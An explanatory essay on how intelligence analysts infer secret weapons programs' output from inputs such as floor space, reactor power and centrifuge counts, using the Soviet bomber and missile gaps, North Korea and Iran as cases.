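# Inferring a secret program's output from its capacity, and why the inference fails

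## How outsiders infer a secret program's results from its inputs

A capacity estimate is a figure for a program's output, calculated from inputs such as floor space, machines, electric power, raw materials or money. Intelligence services make these estimates of foreign weapons programs because outsiders cannot count the finished weapons. An analyst who cannot watch tanks leave a factory can measure the factory and estimate how many tanks a plant of that size would be expected to build. American analysts reasoned this way about Soviet bombers in the 1950s, and researchers now do the same with the chips of companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI).

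Observers fall back on inputs because results are easier to hide. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, an account of Cold War intelligence, the Soviet Union guarded the details of its strategic programs most closely. A finished missile can fit in a shed, but the plant that built it needs a large roof, a rail spur, a power line and workers who go home at night. Spending also leaves traces. In *A New Source for Figures on Soviet Military Output*, a declassified CIA article, Freeman reasoned that Soviet statistics had to cover all the country's industrial activity, so the published totals for national income and industrial output must include the concealed production of military and space equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* points out that the chillers that keep a large AI data center from overheating are hard to conceal.

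A secret program's inputs are easier to see than its results, but they are still not easy to see. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research organization, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, but that its catalog of large facilities accounts for the location of only 15%. The Soviet Union hid its inputs more thoroughly. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), says that Soviet security hid almost all of the industrial effort behind the missile program from the West. So analysts often have only a partial view of the inputs, even before they try to infer what the program does with them.

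### The chain from capacity to output

The step from inputs to results is a multiplication:

output = rated capacity × utilization × yield × allocation × time

Rated capacity is what a plant or machine would produce if it ran full time at its design performance. A machine designed to make 10,000 cardboard boxes an hour has that rated capacity whether or not anyone switches it on.

Utilization is the share of available time that equipment runs, or the share of the equipment that is in use. The box machine stops while the crew changes box sizes or waits for cardboard. If it runs for 14 hours of a 20-hour working day, its utilization that day is 0.7.

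Yield is usable output per unit of working capacity, as a fraction of the design figure. A worn machine that runs at 90% of its design speed and spoils one box in nine has a yield of 0.8.

Allocation is the share of working capacity devoted to the product the analyst wants to count. If a plant spends six of every ten running hours on pizza boxes and the rest on shoe boxes, its allocation to pizza boxes is 0.6. Military plants can also divide their capacity between products. Time's *The Soviets* reported that the aviation plant that built MiG-25 fighters also made washing machines.

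Time is how long the plant has been operating. A factory that opened in July has made six months' worth of boxes by New Year, whatever its rated annual capacity.

Someone who infers that a plant makes 100 units a month because it can make 100 implicitly assumes that utilization, yield and allocation are all 100%. Real factories rarely come close. Engineers track a similar product of factors, called overall equipment effectiveness: availability (the share of planned time in which the machine runs) times performance (its speed relative to its design speed) times quality (the share of its output without defects). Fuad, Takia and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing operational efficiency through overall equipment efficiency optimization and Kaizen initiatives*, measured this in a carton factory. Over twelve shifts, the machine that makes corrugated board scored between 62% and 78%, with losses that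 included product changes and scheduled maintenance. Such scores are ordinary. *Personalization of the MES System to the Needs of Highly Variable Production*, a study of factory software, puts most manufacturers near 60% and treats 85% as world class. The engineers' formula leaves out allocation, presumably because a factory's managers already know what they are making, but an outsider has to guess it.

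Whole industries also run below capacity. The US Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* release gives an average operating rate of 78.2% for American factories over 1972–2024, and 75.7% for the second quarter of 2026. No broad group of industries has ever reached 100%. The rates would be lower if measured against full-time running at design performance. The Federal Reserve instead uses "sustainable maximum output", which already excludes normal downtime and assumes that a plant can get all the materials and labor it needs. However, American manufacturing as a whole has passed 90% only in wartime, and a government that treats a weapons program as urgent may run it much harder than a peacetime average suggests.

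Small discounts multiply into a large one. Take a plant with a rated capacity of 100 units a month. It runs 70% of the time, its working machines give 80% of the usable output in their design, and 60% of the work goes to the product in question. Then

100 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 33.6

or about 34 units a month. Over a year the plant makes about 400 units, where an analyst who equated capacity with output would have reported 1,200. None of the three figures describes a plant in crisis.

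An outsider seldom knows the factors even that well. Suppose the analyst separates yield into speed and quality, as the engineers do, so that output is rated capacity multiplied by four unknown fractions, and knows only that each fraction is between 0.5 and 1. Output could then be anywhere from about 6% (0.5⁴) to 100% of rated capacity, a sixteenfold range. The extremes require all four factors to be at the same end of their ranges. If the factors vary independently and every value between 0.5 and 1 is equally likely, average output is about 32% (0.75⁴) of rated capacity, and output close to 100% is very unlikely. Independence is a generous assumption, though, because a plant short of good steel may idle some machines and feed poor steel to the others, which lowers utilization and yield together.

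### What a program could, does and will produce

Rated capacity supports only a claim about what a program could produce. To estimate what it is producing, an analyst also needs its current utilization, yield and allocation. To forecast what it will produce, the analyst needs future values for all of these and for capacity, and some of them may depend on decisions that the program's owners have not yet made. Readers of capacity estimates often confuse these three claims.

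The American dispute over the "missile gap" centered on this confusion. In 1959 Defense Secretary Neil McElroy warned in testimony that the Soviet Union could soon have three missiles for every American one. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, said that there was no gap. According to Parkinson and Potter, he attributed the change largely to the intelligence agencies now estimating what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. Senators asked why the standard had changed, and CIA director Allen Dulles had to insist repeatedly that the new estimate did not rest on that change alone. Rovere (1960), in *The Missile Gap*, reported that the public instead took Gates to mean that the CIA had somehow learned that Soviet production was less impressive than Moscow wanted people to believe.

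The estimate behind that hearing was based partly on production capacity. Its drafters tied the low end of their forecast of Soviet intercontinental missiles to the output of one plant and the high end to that of two. They projected 140 to 200 missiles on launchers for mid-1961, when the actual number was four, and 350 to 450 for mid-1963, when the Soviets had 91. Later in 1960, after a full re-examination, a further *National Intelligence Estimate*, as published by the State Department, acknowledged that its drafters had "no direct evidence" of the current or planned production rate.

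The four launchers were under 3% of the projected minimum of 140, less than the 6% that four factors of one half would give. Ordinary factory losses do not account for so large a shortfall. Parkinson and Potter say the estimate's major flaw was ignorance of a Soviet decision to limit deployment of the SS-6, the first Soviet intercontinental missile. Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, adds that the leadership had chosen to wait for a more suitable second-generation missile. An analyst could have judged both plants correctly and still made this mistake, because the decision was not visible in the plants.

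A claim about what a program could make can also turn into a claim about what it has, without anyone intending the change. In his January 2003 State of the Union speech, quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2003), President George W. Bush cited an intelligence estimate that Iraq "had the materials to produce" up to 500 tons of the chemical weapons agents sarin, mustard and VX. An editorial from VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, drew on the speech but said that by one estimate Iraq "had hundreds of tons" of the same agents. The editorial kept the word "estimated" but changed what was being estimated from materials to weapons. That change skips several steps, because a stockpile is what remains of past production after its owner has used some, destroyed some or let some decay.

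The US intelligence estimate on Iraq, in the text published by the Carnegie Endowment, makes claims about both Iraq's capacity and its stockpile. Its drafters cited clandestine reports that Iraq had covertly bought chemicals and equipment "sufficient to allow" limited production. They conceded that they had little specific information on the stockpile, but put it at probably 100 metric tons or more and possibly as much as 500. The purchases were evidence about what Iraq could make, but estimating how much it had stored required evidence about the stockpile itself.

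Garthoff offers a reason why intelligence officers tolerate inferring output from capacity. American estimators leaned toward the worst plausible threat rather than the most likely one because they believed that an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only mean too much insurance. That may be a sensible rule for deciding how many missiles to buy, but it leads to error when a reader takes the resulting estimate as a description of what the other side has.

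### What the method offers, and where it fails

Capacity sets a ceiling on output if the analyst has found the input that limits it. Suppose a soft-drinks plant has only one filling line, rated at 100 crates an hour. An analyst who knows this can reject a rumor that the plant ships 150 an hour without a source inside, however many labels and bottle caps the plant buys. An analyst who measures the warehouse instead might correctly conclude that the plant can't ship more than 5,000 an hour, but that ceiling is so far above the filling line's limit that it reveals little about output.

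The ceiling is valid only if the rated figure is right, and for a secret program that figure is usually the analyst's own estimate of what the machines were built to do. If the analyst assumes 100 units a month but the program's engineers have tuned the process to give 130, yield is 1.3 relative to the analyst's figure. With utilization at 0.9 and the whole plant on one product, output is 117 a month, above the supposed maximum. Improvements of this size do not always require new buildings that a satellite could photograph. In the carton factory that Fuad and colleagues studied, low-cost changes raised equipment effectiveness by 29% on the finished-goods line and 9% on the corrugated-board line. The machines still did not exceed their design performance, but they would have exceeded any ceiling that an outsider had based on their earlier output.

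Intelligence estimates have also been too low. Garthoff records that in the mid-1950s American agencies underestimated the Soviet Union's supply of uranium and its production of uranium-235, the isotope used in weapons. In the same decade they overestimated the growth of the Soviet submarine fleet and wrongly credited the country with an aircraft carrier force. A critic who assumes that capacity estimates are always too high will sometimes be as far off as the estimators.

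When nothing else is known, capacity is also a reasonable place to start. The American drafters of 1960 had no direct evidence of a production rate, but they could estimate how much one or two plants could produce. Their successors had far more data, but the CIA's *Soviet Military Production, 1975-88* describes major gaps in it, which analysts filled with assumptions that sometimes differed substantially. As a result, their production estimates for a few important weapon systems were far apart. It is better to discount a rated figure at once to reflect what ordinary factories achieve, and revise the discount as evidence comes in, than to assume full output until someone proves otherwise.

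A secret program may produce less than its capacity because of inefficiency, bottlenecks or choice. Working machines produce less than they were designed to if they run slowly or spoil what they make. A shortage of some other input, such as skilled welders or a scarce alloy, can idle machines that the analyst counted. The owners may also choose to make less than they could, as the Soviet leadership did when it held back the SS-6, or put the plant to another use.

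## Factory floor space and the overestimate of Soviet bombers

Between 1955 and 1957, American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to build several times as many heavy bombers as it did. This was the "bomber gap," which came before the missile gap. The agencies worried most about the M-4, a four-engine jet they called the Bison, which seemed nearly as capable as the American B-52. A single factory built it, Airframe Plant No. 23 at Fili, about four miles west of the Kremlin. Outsiders can follow the agencies' reasoning unusually closely because the CIA has declassified forecasts of Soviet bomber strength, along with working papers on the plant and on aircraft production in general.

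### Measuring the plant

In October 1957 the CIA's *Estimated Floorspace of Moscow/Fili Airframe Plant No. 23* put the plant's floor space at a minimum of 2.8 million square feet. The analysts started by measuring the roofs in German aerial photographs from September 1942, which gave about 2.1 million square feet. Photographs from above don't show how many stories a building has, so the analysts added 280,000 square feet for upper floors, based mainly on recent ground photographs and reports from German prisoners of war who had been at the plant. They then added 420,000 square feet for three large new buildings, which they knew from ground photographs and believed the Soviets had finished by early 1956.

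The analysts knew much less about what went on inside the plant. They could identify the final assembly hall, which took up 7% of the floor space, but they had no information on its layout. They also conceded that they did not know what the three new buildings were for. Reports that Bison production had started and reports that construction had started on two of the buildings had nearly the same dates, so the analysts tentatively linked those two to the Bison. Until better information arrived, they assumed that workers made subassemblies in those two and wings or fuselages in the third. The prisoners could not help, because the plant had changed a good deal since they left.

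The analysts did not convert their floor-space figures into a production rate. Their study also came nine months after the January 1957 forecast of Soviet bomber strength, so it cannot have caused that forecast's error. It does show that an outsider could learn a lot about the plant from its buildings, but little about what the plant was making.

### From floor space to aircraft per month

To estimate aircraft output from floor space, an analyst needs to know how much a given area can produce. An earlier CIA paper, *Computation of Input Requirements of the Aircraft Industry of the USSR* (1952), gives one such figure for a hypothetical plant with a million square feet of floor space. Working three shifts, the plant would make 700,000 pounds of airframe (an aircraft's structure without its engines) a month at its peak. The paper uses American data and assumes that a Soviet plant would be equally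 efficient overall.

They wanted to estimate energy use, and they were not writing about Fili, but their ratio gives a rough ceiling for any airframe plant of known size. Production tables in the CIA's *The Aircraft Industry of the Sino-Soviet Bloc 1960* (1961) imply that a Bison airframe weighed about 104,000 pounds. The ceiling for Fili would then be

2.8 × 700,000 ÷ 104,000 ≈ 19 Bisons a month

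This calculation is only an illustration, and there is no evidence that the CIA's analysts ever made it. Observers at the time estimated that the plant actually built two or three Bisons a month, between a tenth and a sixth of the ceiling.

The 1952 authors put more work into labor than into floor space. Their formula for a plant at full capacity amounts to this:

workers = (aircraft per month × airframe weight × direct hours per pound) ÷ (effective hours per worker × share of direct workers)

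Direct workers are those who work on the aircraft itself. The estimate assumed 182 working hours a month, 70% of them effective, and a workforce that was half direct. One large aircraft in the tables, the Type 31, had an airframe of 49,000 pounds and needed one direct hour per pound. Building one a month would therefore take 49,000 direct hours, or 385 direct workers at 127.4 effective hours each, and about 770 workers in all.

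An analyst who knows the size of the workforce can run the formula backwards to estimate output, but the result may be far too high. Under the formula's assumptions, office staff and half of the indirect factory workers stay on the payroll however little the plant makes, so a plant running at 20% of capacity still employs 45% of its full workforce. An analyst who counted those workers and assumed that output was proportional to employment would estimate more than twice the plant's real production.

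The hours per pound also fall as a plant gains experience, which manufacturers describe with a learning curve. The CIA's *Ruble-Dollar Ratio for Soviet Aircraft* (1960) gives the example of an 80-percent curve, on which each doubling of the number built cuts the unit cost by a fifth. If the first aircraft costs $100,000, the second costs $80,000 and the fourth $64,000. The 1952 study uses a nearly identical curve for labor, in which hours per pound are inversely proportional to the cube root of the number built. The first airframe then takes ten times as much direct labor as the thousandth, and the fortieth takes about three times as much as the thousandth.

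Fili had built only about 40 Bisons by late 1956. If the ceiling of 19 a month describes a plant on its thousandth airframe, the same workforce could build only six or seven a month at its fortieth, and might build about two with one shift instead of three. That matches what observers reported, but it proves little because both adjustments are guesses. An outsider who knew only the plant's floor space could have justified an estimate of either two or 19 a month.

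The learning curve can also make an overestimate worse. It depends on the total number of aircraft a plant has built, regardless of how long that took, so a plant that builds slowly also learns slowly. An analyst who assumes high production therefore also assumes the drop in labor needed per aircraft that would make high production possible. CIA analysts acknowledged in 1952 that the underlying numbers were weak. The Air Force had estimates of direct labor hours per pound, but not for Soviet aircraft, and the CIA analysts saw no way to apply those figures to Soviet production.

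By 1956 the agency was relying more on American experience. The CIA's *Quarterly Estimate of the Production of Aircraft in the Sino-Soviet Bloc* (1956) used a method drawn from the American aircraft industry's record since the Second World War, and described new Soviet models as advancing along a "production acceleration curve". It credited Fili with 13 Bisons in the first quarter and 16 in the second. It did not state how far those figures came from the curve, but they rise as such a curve would. Evidence that arrived too late to include suggested that the plant had built fewer than ten in the two quarters combined.

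### How a ceiling became a forecast

The American agencies issued their joint forecasts as National Intelligence Estimates. The estimate of March 1956, NIE 11-56, appears in the CIA history of Cold War intelligence. NIE 11-56 explained that the evidence was too incomplete to forecast three years ahead from present trends alone, so it also relied on judgments of how Soviet leaders might see their own future needs. It described the forces in the estimate as ones that the Soviet Union "could acquire, and which we believe it is likely to acquire", but would not say with confidence that the Soviet Union would have them.

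In January 1957 the agencies used nearly the same reasoning in a special estimate, the CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the Continental US in Mid-1960* (SNIE 11-6-57). They forecast that the Soviet Union would probably have about 1,500 long-range bombers by mid-1960. About 700 would be Badgers, medium bombers that could reach most American targets only on one-way missions. The other 800 would be heavy bombers, 500 Bisons and 300 of the slower, turboprop Bears. In October 1956 the Soviets had about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears in service.

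The drafters reached these numbers by reasoning about Soviet needs. They assumed that Soviet leaders would consider a stronger force against the United States mandatory. They also expected that long-range missiles would not be ready in useful numbers before mid-1960, so Soviet leaders would have to depend on aircraft. They therefore concluded that the Soviet Union would put substantial effort into heavy bombers. As evidence they cited a growing number of bomber regiments, the replacement of older aircraft, the introduction of the Bison and the Bear, and signs of work on in-flight refueling, but no production rate.

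The forecasters used capacity only to check their forecast. They judged it to be "within" estimated Soviet production capabilities, although the Soviets would have to assign a larger share of their aircraft plants to heavy bombers. If the ceiling for Fili alone was anywhere near 19 a month, forecasts of 150, 300 or 500 Bisons would all have passed, so the check could not show which was most likely. The figure of 500 came from the assumed Soviet requirement, and the capacity estimate then made it appear to have independent support.

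The same drafters were more careful about tankers, the aircraft that refuel bombers in flight. They calculated that 500 Bisons would need some 350 tankers, and judged that the Soviet Union could build both by mid-1960. But they doubted that it would build so many tankers, because bombers would have priority and would already need more factory space. They thought it could build about 150 tankers without disrupting the bomber program. With bombers, they had assumed from a supposed requirement that the Soviet Union would build as many as it could.

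The intelligence chiefs of the State Department, the Army, the Navy and the Joint Staff added a paragraph warning that the Soviet Union might put less effort into heavy bombers than the estimate assumed.

### The Army's dissent

The Army's intelligence chief went further and rejected the heavy-bomber figures in a footnote. He started from the aircraft the Soviets already had and the rate at which they were adding more. To go from 40 Bisons to 500 by mid-1960, he pointed out, the Soviets would have to add more than ten a month. The evidence showed two to three a month, and that rate had been roughly constant for some time. To reach the higher rate, the Soviets would have to take over factories that were making other aircraft and run every factory at or near its best possible rate.

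The forecast had the number of Bisons rising from 40 on October 1, 1956 to 500 on July 1, 1960. That required (500 − 40) ÷ 45 months, or 10.2 Bisons a month. Other monthly rates give very different totals.

| Bisons added per month | Bisons by July 1960 | What the rate represents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 130 | Low end of observed output |
| 3 | 175 | High end of observed output |
| 3.1 | 180 | The Army's lower figure |
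| 10.2 | 500 | The January 1957 forecast |
| 19 | about 900 | The illustrative ceiling for Fili |

The Army proposed a range of 180 to 500, with present production at the bottom and the full forecast at the top. This was a clear improvement because readers could see that the larger number depended on a speed-up nobody had observed. But the range was still generous, since the Army based the lower end on a rate slightly above the highest in the evidence and accepted the forecast as possible at the upper end.

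The Soviets built fewer than 100 Bisons, according to the CIA history. A 1961 CIA report gives a higher figure, 143 by the end of 1960, and states that this could be six too low or nine too high. The two totals conflict, but even on the higher one, the Soviets had built about 134 by mid-1960, which is close to what two a month would have given and below the bottom of the Army's range.

Extending current production worked less well for the Bear. The Army estimated 240 to 300 for mid-1960, again basing the lower figure on current output. But the 1961 report shows 17 Bears built in 1955, 35 in 1956 and none in the next four years, when their plant overhauled existing Bears and built airliners. The history says that about 100 Bears stayed in service throughout the Cold War, which does not fit those tables either. By both accounts, the Army's lower figure was more than double the actual number.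 An observed production rate is better evidence than a ceiling, but forecasting from it also requires assuming that the plant's owners will carry on as before.

### The air display and the plant sightings

The alarm had begun with a Moscow air display in 1955. According to the CIA history, the same ten Bisons seem to have flown around the reviewing stand in different formations, which gave the impression of at least 20. Analysts then added the aircraft that normal procedures and maintenance would have kept on the ground, and concluded that the Soviets might have as many as 40.

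The Soviets caused only the first of these two doublings. The second came from the standard assumption that roughly half of a bomber fleet can fly on a given day. This was reasonable for an ordinary day, but the Soviets had apparently made a special effort and flown every Bison they had. Even if observers had counted the ten correctly, they would have estimated a fleet of 20 under the same assumption.

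The display also changed what analysts believed about Soviet plans. A 1954 American estimate had projected about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959, with the Soviets moving toward such aircraft in orderly steps. The sudden appearance of so many Bisons suggested a crash program, and estimates of production climbed quickly. In July 1955 the Soviets showed three Bears for the first time, which strengthened the impression of a crash program.

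By the summer of 1956, Soviet heavy bomber production looked alarmingly high compared with American production. The CIA quarterly estimate put Soviet production at 67 heavy bombers of both types in the first half of the year, while the United States accepted delivery of 16. The revised tables in the CIA's 1961 report show 60 Soviet and 75 American heavy bombers for all of 1956.

Observers corrected the count largely by watching the Fili plant. New Bisons left through the airfield next door, so observers could see finished aircraft without seeing the production lines. The July 1956 quarterly estimate cut its figure for production through 1955 to at most 27, citing how few Bisons had been seen at the plant. It still put the total at 56 by the end of June, but the late evidence pointed to about 35.

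Sightings were also subject to error. In late 1960 poor visibility hampered the observers, and the analysts could not tell whether Fili had finished five or six Bisons that quarter, so they chose six. An error of one aircraft in a quarter is small compared with the difference between two bombers a month and ten a month, but if the history's total of fewer than 100 is right, larger errors must have accumulated somewhere.

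By May 1957, observed deliveries of Soviet heavy bombers were well below the forecast. In the CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957), members of the board that drafted the national estimates thought that Soviet units probably had 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears. A 1956 estimate had projected about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears by mid-1957. The board members wrote that the program had "again lagged behind our estimates" and that this called the figure of 800 heavy bombers into question.

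They did not revise the estimate at once, because inconclusive signs suggested that Bison production was at last rising and they wanted several more months of evidence before forecasting the future force. They also doubted that they should publish new bomber figures separately from the other military forecasts.

The history also credits better analytical techniques and new sources, including the first photographs from the U-2, a high-altitude American spy plane. It does not separate the U-2's contribution from that of the other evidence. Plant sightings had already lowered the Bison count by June 1956, so the photographs cannot be the only reason the estimate fell.

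The forecasts then fell in two steps. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster* compared them for the White House, where Eisenhower was an aide to his father, the president. The 1957 estimate was 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers for 1960, though the Army, Navy and Joint Staff disputed the higher numbers. The 1958 estimate was 100 to 200, because its drafters now believed the Soviets had probably decided against a rapid buildup with their existing models.

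The error affected American bomber production. According to Time's *Defense Airplane Slowdown*, Defense Secretary Charles Wilson called for raising the B-52 production goal from 17 a month to 20. He later lowered it to 15 and said that American intelligence had overrated Soviet production.

### Where the error came from

By January 1957 the display was no longer inflating the starting count. The estimate's figure of 40 Bisons in October 1956 fits well with the 48 that the 1961 report shows for the end of that year. Nearly all of the error lay in the 460 Bisons that the estimate projected the Soviets would add. At the observed rate they would have added 90 to 135. The remaining 325 to 370 depended on a speed-up that the estimate based mainly on the assumed needs of Soviet leaders. The forecast was too high by about 366 on the 1961 count, or by more than 400 if the Soviets built fewer than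 100, so the expected speed-up accounts for most of the error in either case.

The claim about capacity was probably sound. The 1961 tables show that in 1956 Soviet plants made 25 million pounds of medium-bomber airframes, almost all for Badgers, and only 2.6 million pounds for Bisons. Raising Bison output to 10.2 a month would have taken roughly another 10 million pounds a year, about two-fifths of the weight that went into medium bombers. Plants take time to switch from one bomber to another, and a pound of Badger may not take the same work as a pound of Bison. Still, Soviet industry was plainly large enough to build many more heavy bombers, but it used most of its bomber capacity for the smaller Badger.

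The overestimate came from reasoning about production as well as from assumed intentions. The requirement could not have produced a credible forecast of 500 if the drafters had thought Soviet industry too small to meet it. If the figure of 29 Bisons for early 1956 came from the American curve, production reasoning also contributed to errors in the current count. The display, in turn, influenced the assumptions about intentions. It had helped persuade analysts that a crash program was under way, and they could still believe this after correcting the number of aircraft.

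The 1954 projection suggests what the agencies might have forecast without the display. Its figure of about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959 was close to the number the Soviets built. The Fili plant grew by nearly a fifth between the end of the Second World War and early 1956, if the CIA's floor-space figures are right, but that growth can't explain a forecast five times as large. The American view of what the Soviet leaders wanted had changed far more.

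That view had some basis, because the Soviets did want to be able to strike the United States. But they came to rely on missiles to do it, and they seem never to have thought the Bison a satisfactory aircraft. CIA analysts writing in 1961 thought that the success of the missile program might explain why Bison production slowed in late 1957. Meanwhile Fili kept expanding. The CIA's later *Moskva Airframe Plant Fili 23*, which drew on photographs, reported further construction at the plant and 12 large helicopters but no Bisons on its airfield.

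## Why reactors, centrifuges and budgets yield more or less than expected

The CIA's aircraft analysts had no reliable figure for how many pounds of airframe a Soviet factory could make per square foot. The equivalent figures for nuclear materials are better known, because a reactor that gives off a known amount of heat creates a predictable amount of plutonium, and a centrifuge of a known type can do only so much work in a year. But outsiders have still misjudged nuclear output by a factor of two or more, in both directions, because they also need to know how long the reactor ran, how many centrifuges were running and what type they were.

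### A reactor's running time

A reactor makes plutonium as a by-product of making heat. Uranium atoms release neutrons when they split, and other uranium atoms in the fuel absorb some of these neutrons and turn into plutonium. More heat means more splitting, so heat and plutonium rise together. For the simple reactors that countries have used to make plutonium for weapons, arms-control analysts use a rule of thumb:

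plutonium (grams) ≈ thermal power (megawatts) × days × share of time running × 0.9

Thermal power is the heat the reactor gives off, which is several times the electricity a power station could make from it. The yield of 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day falls somewhat if fuel stays in the reactor long, because the reactor then splits some of the plutonium it has made.

A 20-megawatt reactor that runs 80% of the time makes

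20 × 365 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 5,256 grams

or about 5.3 kilograms a year. If it runs 30% of the time, it makes about 2.0 kilograms. The building, the fuel and the physics are the same in both cases, so an analyst who knows all three perfectly could still be wrong by a factor of more than two and a half.

North Korea's small reactor at Yongbyon is about this size. Most published estimates put its thermal power at 20 to 25 megawatts. It started up in 1986, but inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) did not begin work there until 1992, so outsiders had to guess how much it had run in those six years. The formula gives about 16 kilograms of plutonium for the first three years if the reactor ran 80% of the time, and about 6 kilograms if it ran 30% of the time.

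Analysts also had to guess what happened during a long shutdown of North Korea's reactor in 1989. North Korea said it had removed only a few damaged fuel rods and extracted less than 100 grams of plutonium from them. The IAEA's laboratory analyses did not fit that account. If the operators had replaced the whole core, they could have obtained enough plutonium for one or two bombs. The formula cannot settle this because it gives only the amount of plutonium in the fuel, not whether anyone removed the fuel and chemically separated the plutonium. Measurements on the fuel rods might have settled it, but in 1994 North Korea unloaded the reactor in a way that prevented inspectors from reconstructing its history.

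North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2009, and since then outsiders have had to look for steam and warm water flowing into the river in satellite images to judge whether the reactor is running. The IAEA saw no such signs from December 2018 until July 2021. Assuming 80% running time for 2019 and 2020 would have added about 10.5 kilograms of plutonium that the reactor apparently never made. Steam and warm water are better evidence that a reactor is on than of how much power it is producing.

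The Soviet Union planned to hide these clues from outsiders before it had a production reactor. In *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, the physicist Bukharin quotes a November 1945 letter from Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet atomic project. Kurchatov wanted to move the first plutonium complex to a lakeshore in the Urals, where lake water could cool the plant. The original site would have needed cooling towers, which would have given off large clouds of steam, especially in winter. One objection was that pilots could navigate by the lake, but Kurchatov replied that the area had many lakes of similar shape.

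Secrecy about output extended to the people who made the plutonium. Bukharin cites the memoir of Mikhail Gladyshev, who ran the purification shop at the same complex. His workers packed plutonium paste into a box and sent it to the next plant without knowing how much the box held. Even after Gladyshev became chief engineer, only the director knew the production plan. American analysts, working from outside, were unlikely to know more. *The Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023), an archive's summary of an American estimate from about 1961, reports that the analysts had identified two major plutonium sites but that the evidence supported differing estimates of production.

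A running reactor is also weak evidence of what its owners want. *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia* (Podvig, 2011) describes a family of Soviet reactors that each made about 500 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year. Two, at Seversk in Siberia, ran until 2008, and a third, at Zheleznogorsk, ran until 2010. Russia kept them running because they supplied heat to nearby towns and electricity. An outsider who applied the formula to them in 2005 might have calculated the plutonium output correctly and still misjudged Russia's need for bombs.

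### Installed centrifuges and working ones

The other route to a nuclear weapon uses uranium. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Power stations mostly use uranium enriched to a few percent, while weapons generally use about 90%. The standard measure of the work involved is the separative work unit (SWU). A centrifuge does this work by spinning uranium gas very fast, which partly separates the heavier atoms from the lighter ones. Since one machine achieves little, operators link many of them into groups called cascades. The capacity of a plant is

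SWU a year = machines operating × SWU per machine a year

An outsider can get either number wrong, by counting idle machines or by assuming design performance.

Iran's first production centrifuge, the IR-1, shows both problems. It descends from a Pakistani version of an early European machine, and analysts usually rate that design at two SWU a year or slightly more. In November 2009 the IAEA counted 8,692 centrifuges installed at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, but only 3,936 of them were enriching uranium. Independent analysts calculated the output per machine from the inspectors' figures for enriched uranium. Their results varied with the period and the method, but most were below one SWU a year. The table uses 0.8 as a representative value.

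| Machines counted | SWU per machine a year | Plant capacity (SWU a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 8,692 installed | 2.0 (design) | 17,400 |
| 3,936 operating | 2.0 (design) | 7,900 |
| 8,692 installed | 0.8 (achieved) | 7,000 |
| 3,936 operating | 0.8 (achieved) | 3,100 |

An analyst who assumed that all the plant's installed centrifuges were running, and at their design performance, would have overestimated its output by a factor of five and a half. Either assumption alone would have more than doubled the estimate. The gap between installed and operating centrifuges persisted as the program grew. When Iran negotiated limits in 2013–15, it had about 19,000 centrifuges installed and was using roughly half of them.

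Performance can also improve. Over the winter of 2009–10, the number of machines enriching uranium at Natanz fell slightly, which by itself would have suggested a decline in output, but output rose because each remaining machine did more work. Stuxnet, a computer worm aimed at the plant, was apparently damaging centrifuges around that time.

Outsiders know this much about the IR-1 because inspectors could weigh and sample the enriched uranium rather than infer output from the machines. Purchases alone are much poorer evidence. Libya bought parts for thousands of centrifuges but never had a production plant running.

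In February 2021 Iran ended the extra monitoring it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear agreement, including monitoring of the workshops that make centrifuges. Inspectors kept their access to the declared enrichment plants, so in the first half of 2025 they could still verify the enriched uranium those plants produced and count the cascades inside, but they could not say how many centrifuges Iran had built and stored elsewhere.

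In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed the enrichment sites. The IAEA estimated that on the day the attacks began Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, most of the way to weapons grade. In November 2025 the agency reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge, meaning that it could no longer connect its earlier records to whatever material Iran now held. In February 2026 it still had no access to the bombed plants and could verify neither the size of the stockpile nor whether Iran had stopped enriching. Inspectors did visit some undamaged facilities, including the power reactor at Bushehr, but learned nothing there about the centrifuges. Anyone estimating Iranian enrichment then had to go back to the formula without a reliable value for either term.

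### Reading Soviet enrichment from the power supply

In the 1950s American analysts could not count Soviet enrichment machines, so they tried to measure the plants' electricity use. The Soviet plants used gaseous diffusion, in which compressors push uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers. This takes an enormous amount of power. Lowenhaupt states the premise in *The Decryption of a Picture*, an account from inside the CIA's nuclear energy division, writing that a plant's output of fissionable material is directly proportional to the power it consumes.

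The Soviet Union classified information about electricity in the Urals, where several of its atomic plants were. In August 1958 Charles Reeves, an engineer who had once controlled power flow around Boston, showed Lowenhaupt a Soviet magazine photograph of the Urals grid's control room. A diagram of power stations and transmission lines covered one wall. Censors had taped over the names and the meters.

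Reeves spent months matching the diagram to facts from other sources. He recognized a hydroelectric station because a Soviet trade journal had printed the same arrangement of lines. Another board had eight generator symbols, and British visitors had seen eight generators at a station near Chelyabinsk. An anniversary book on power in the Urals mentioned a 102-mile line from a northern station to the city of Sverdlovsk, but when Reeves measured 102 miles along the railroad, he arrived at the enrichment plant at Verkh Neyvinsk. By his own count, he used 103 references from Soviet newspapers and journals, along with reports from former prisoners of war and photographs taken from balloons.

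In April 1959 he concluded that the enrichment plant received 1,000 megawatts, give or take 15%. U-2 photographs of the site taken three months later showed that his figure was only about 10% too high, an accuracy few outsiders have matched in measuring a secret program's inputs.

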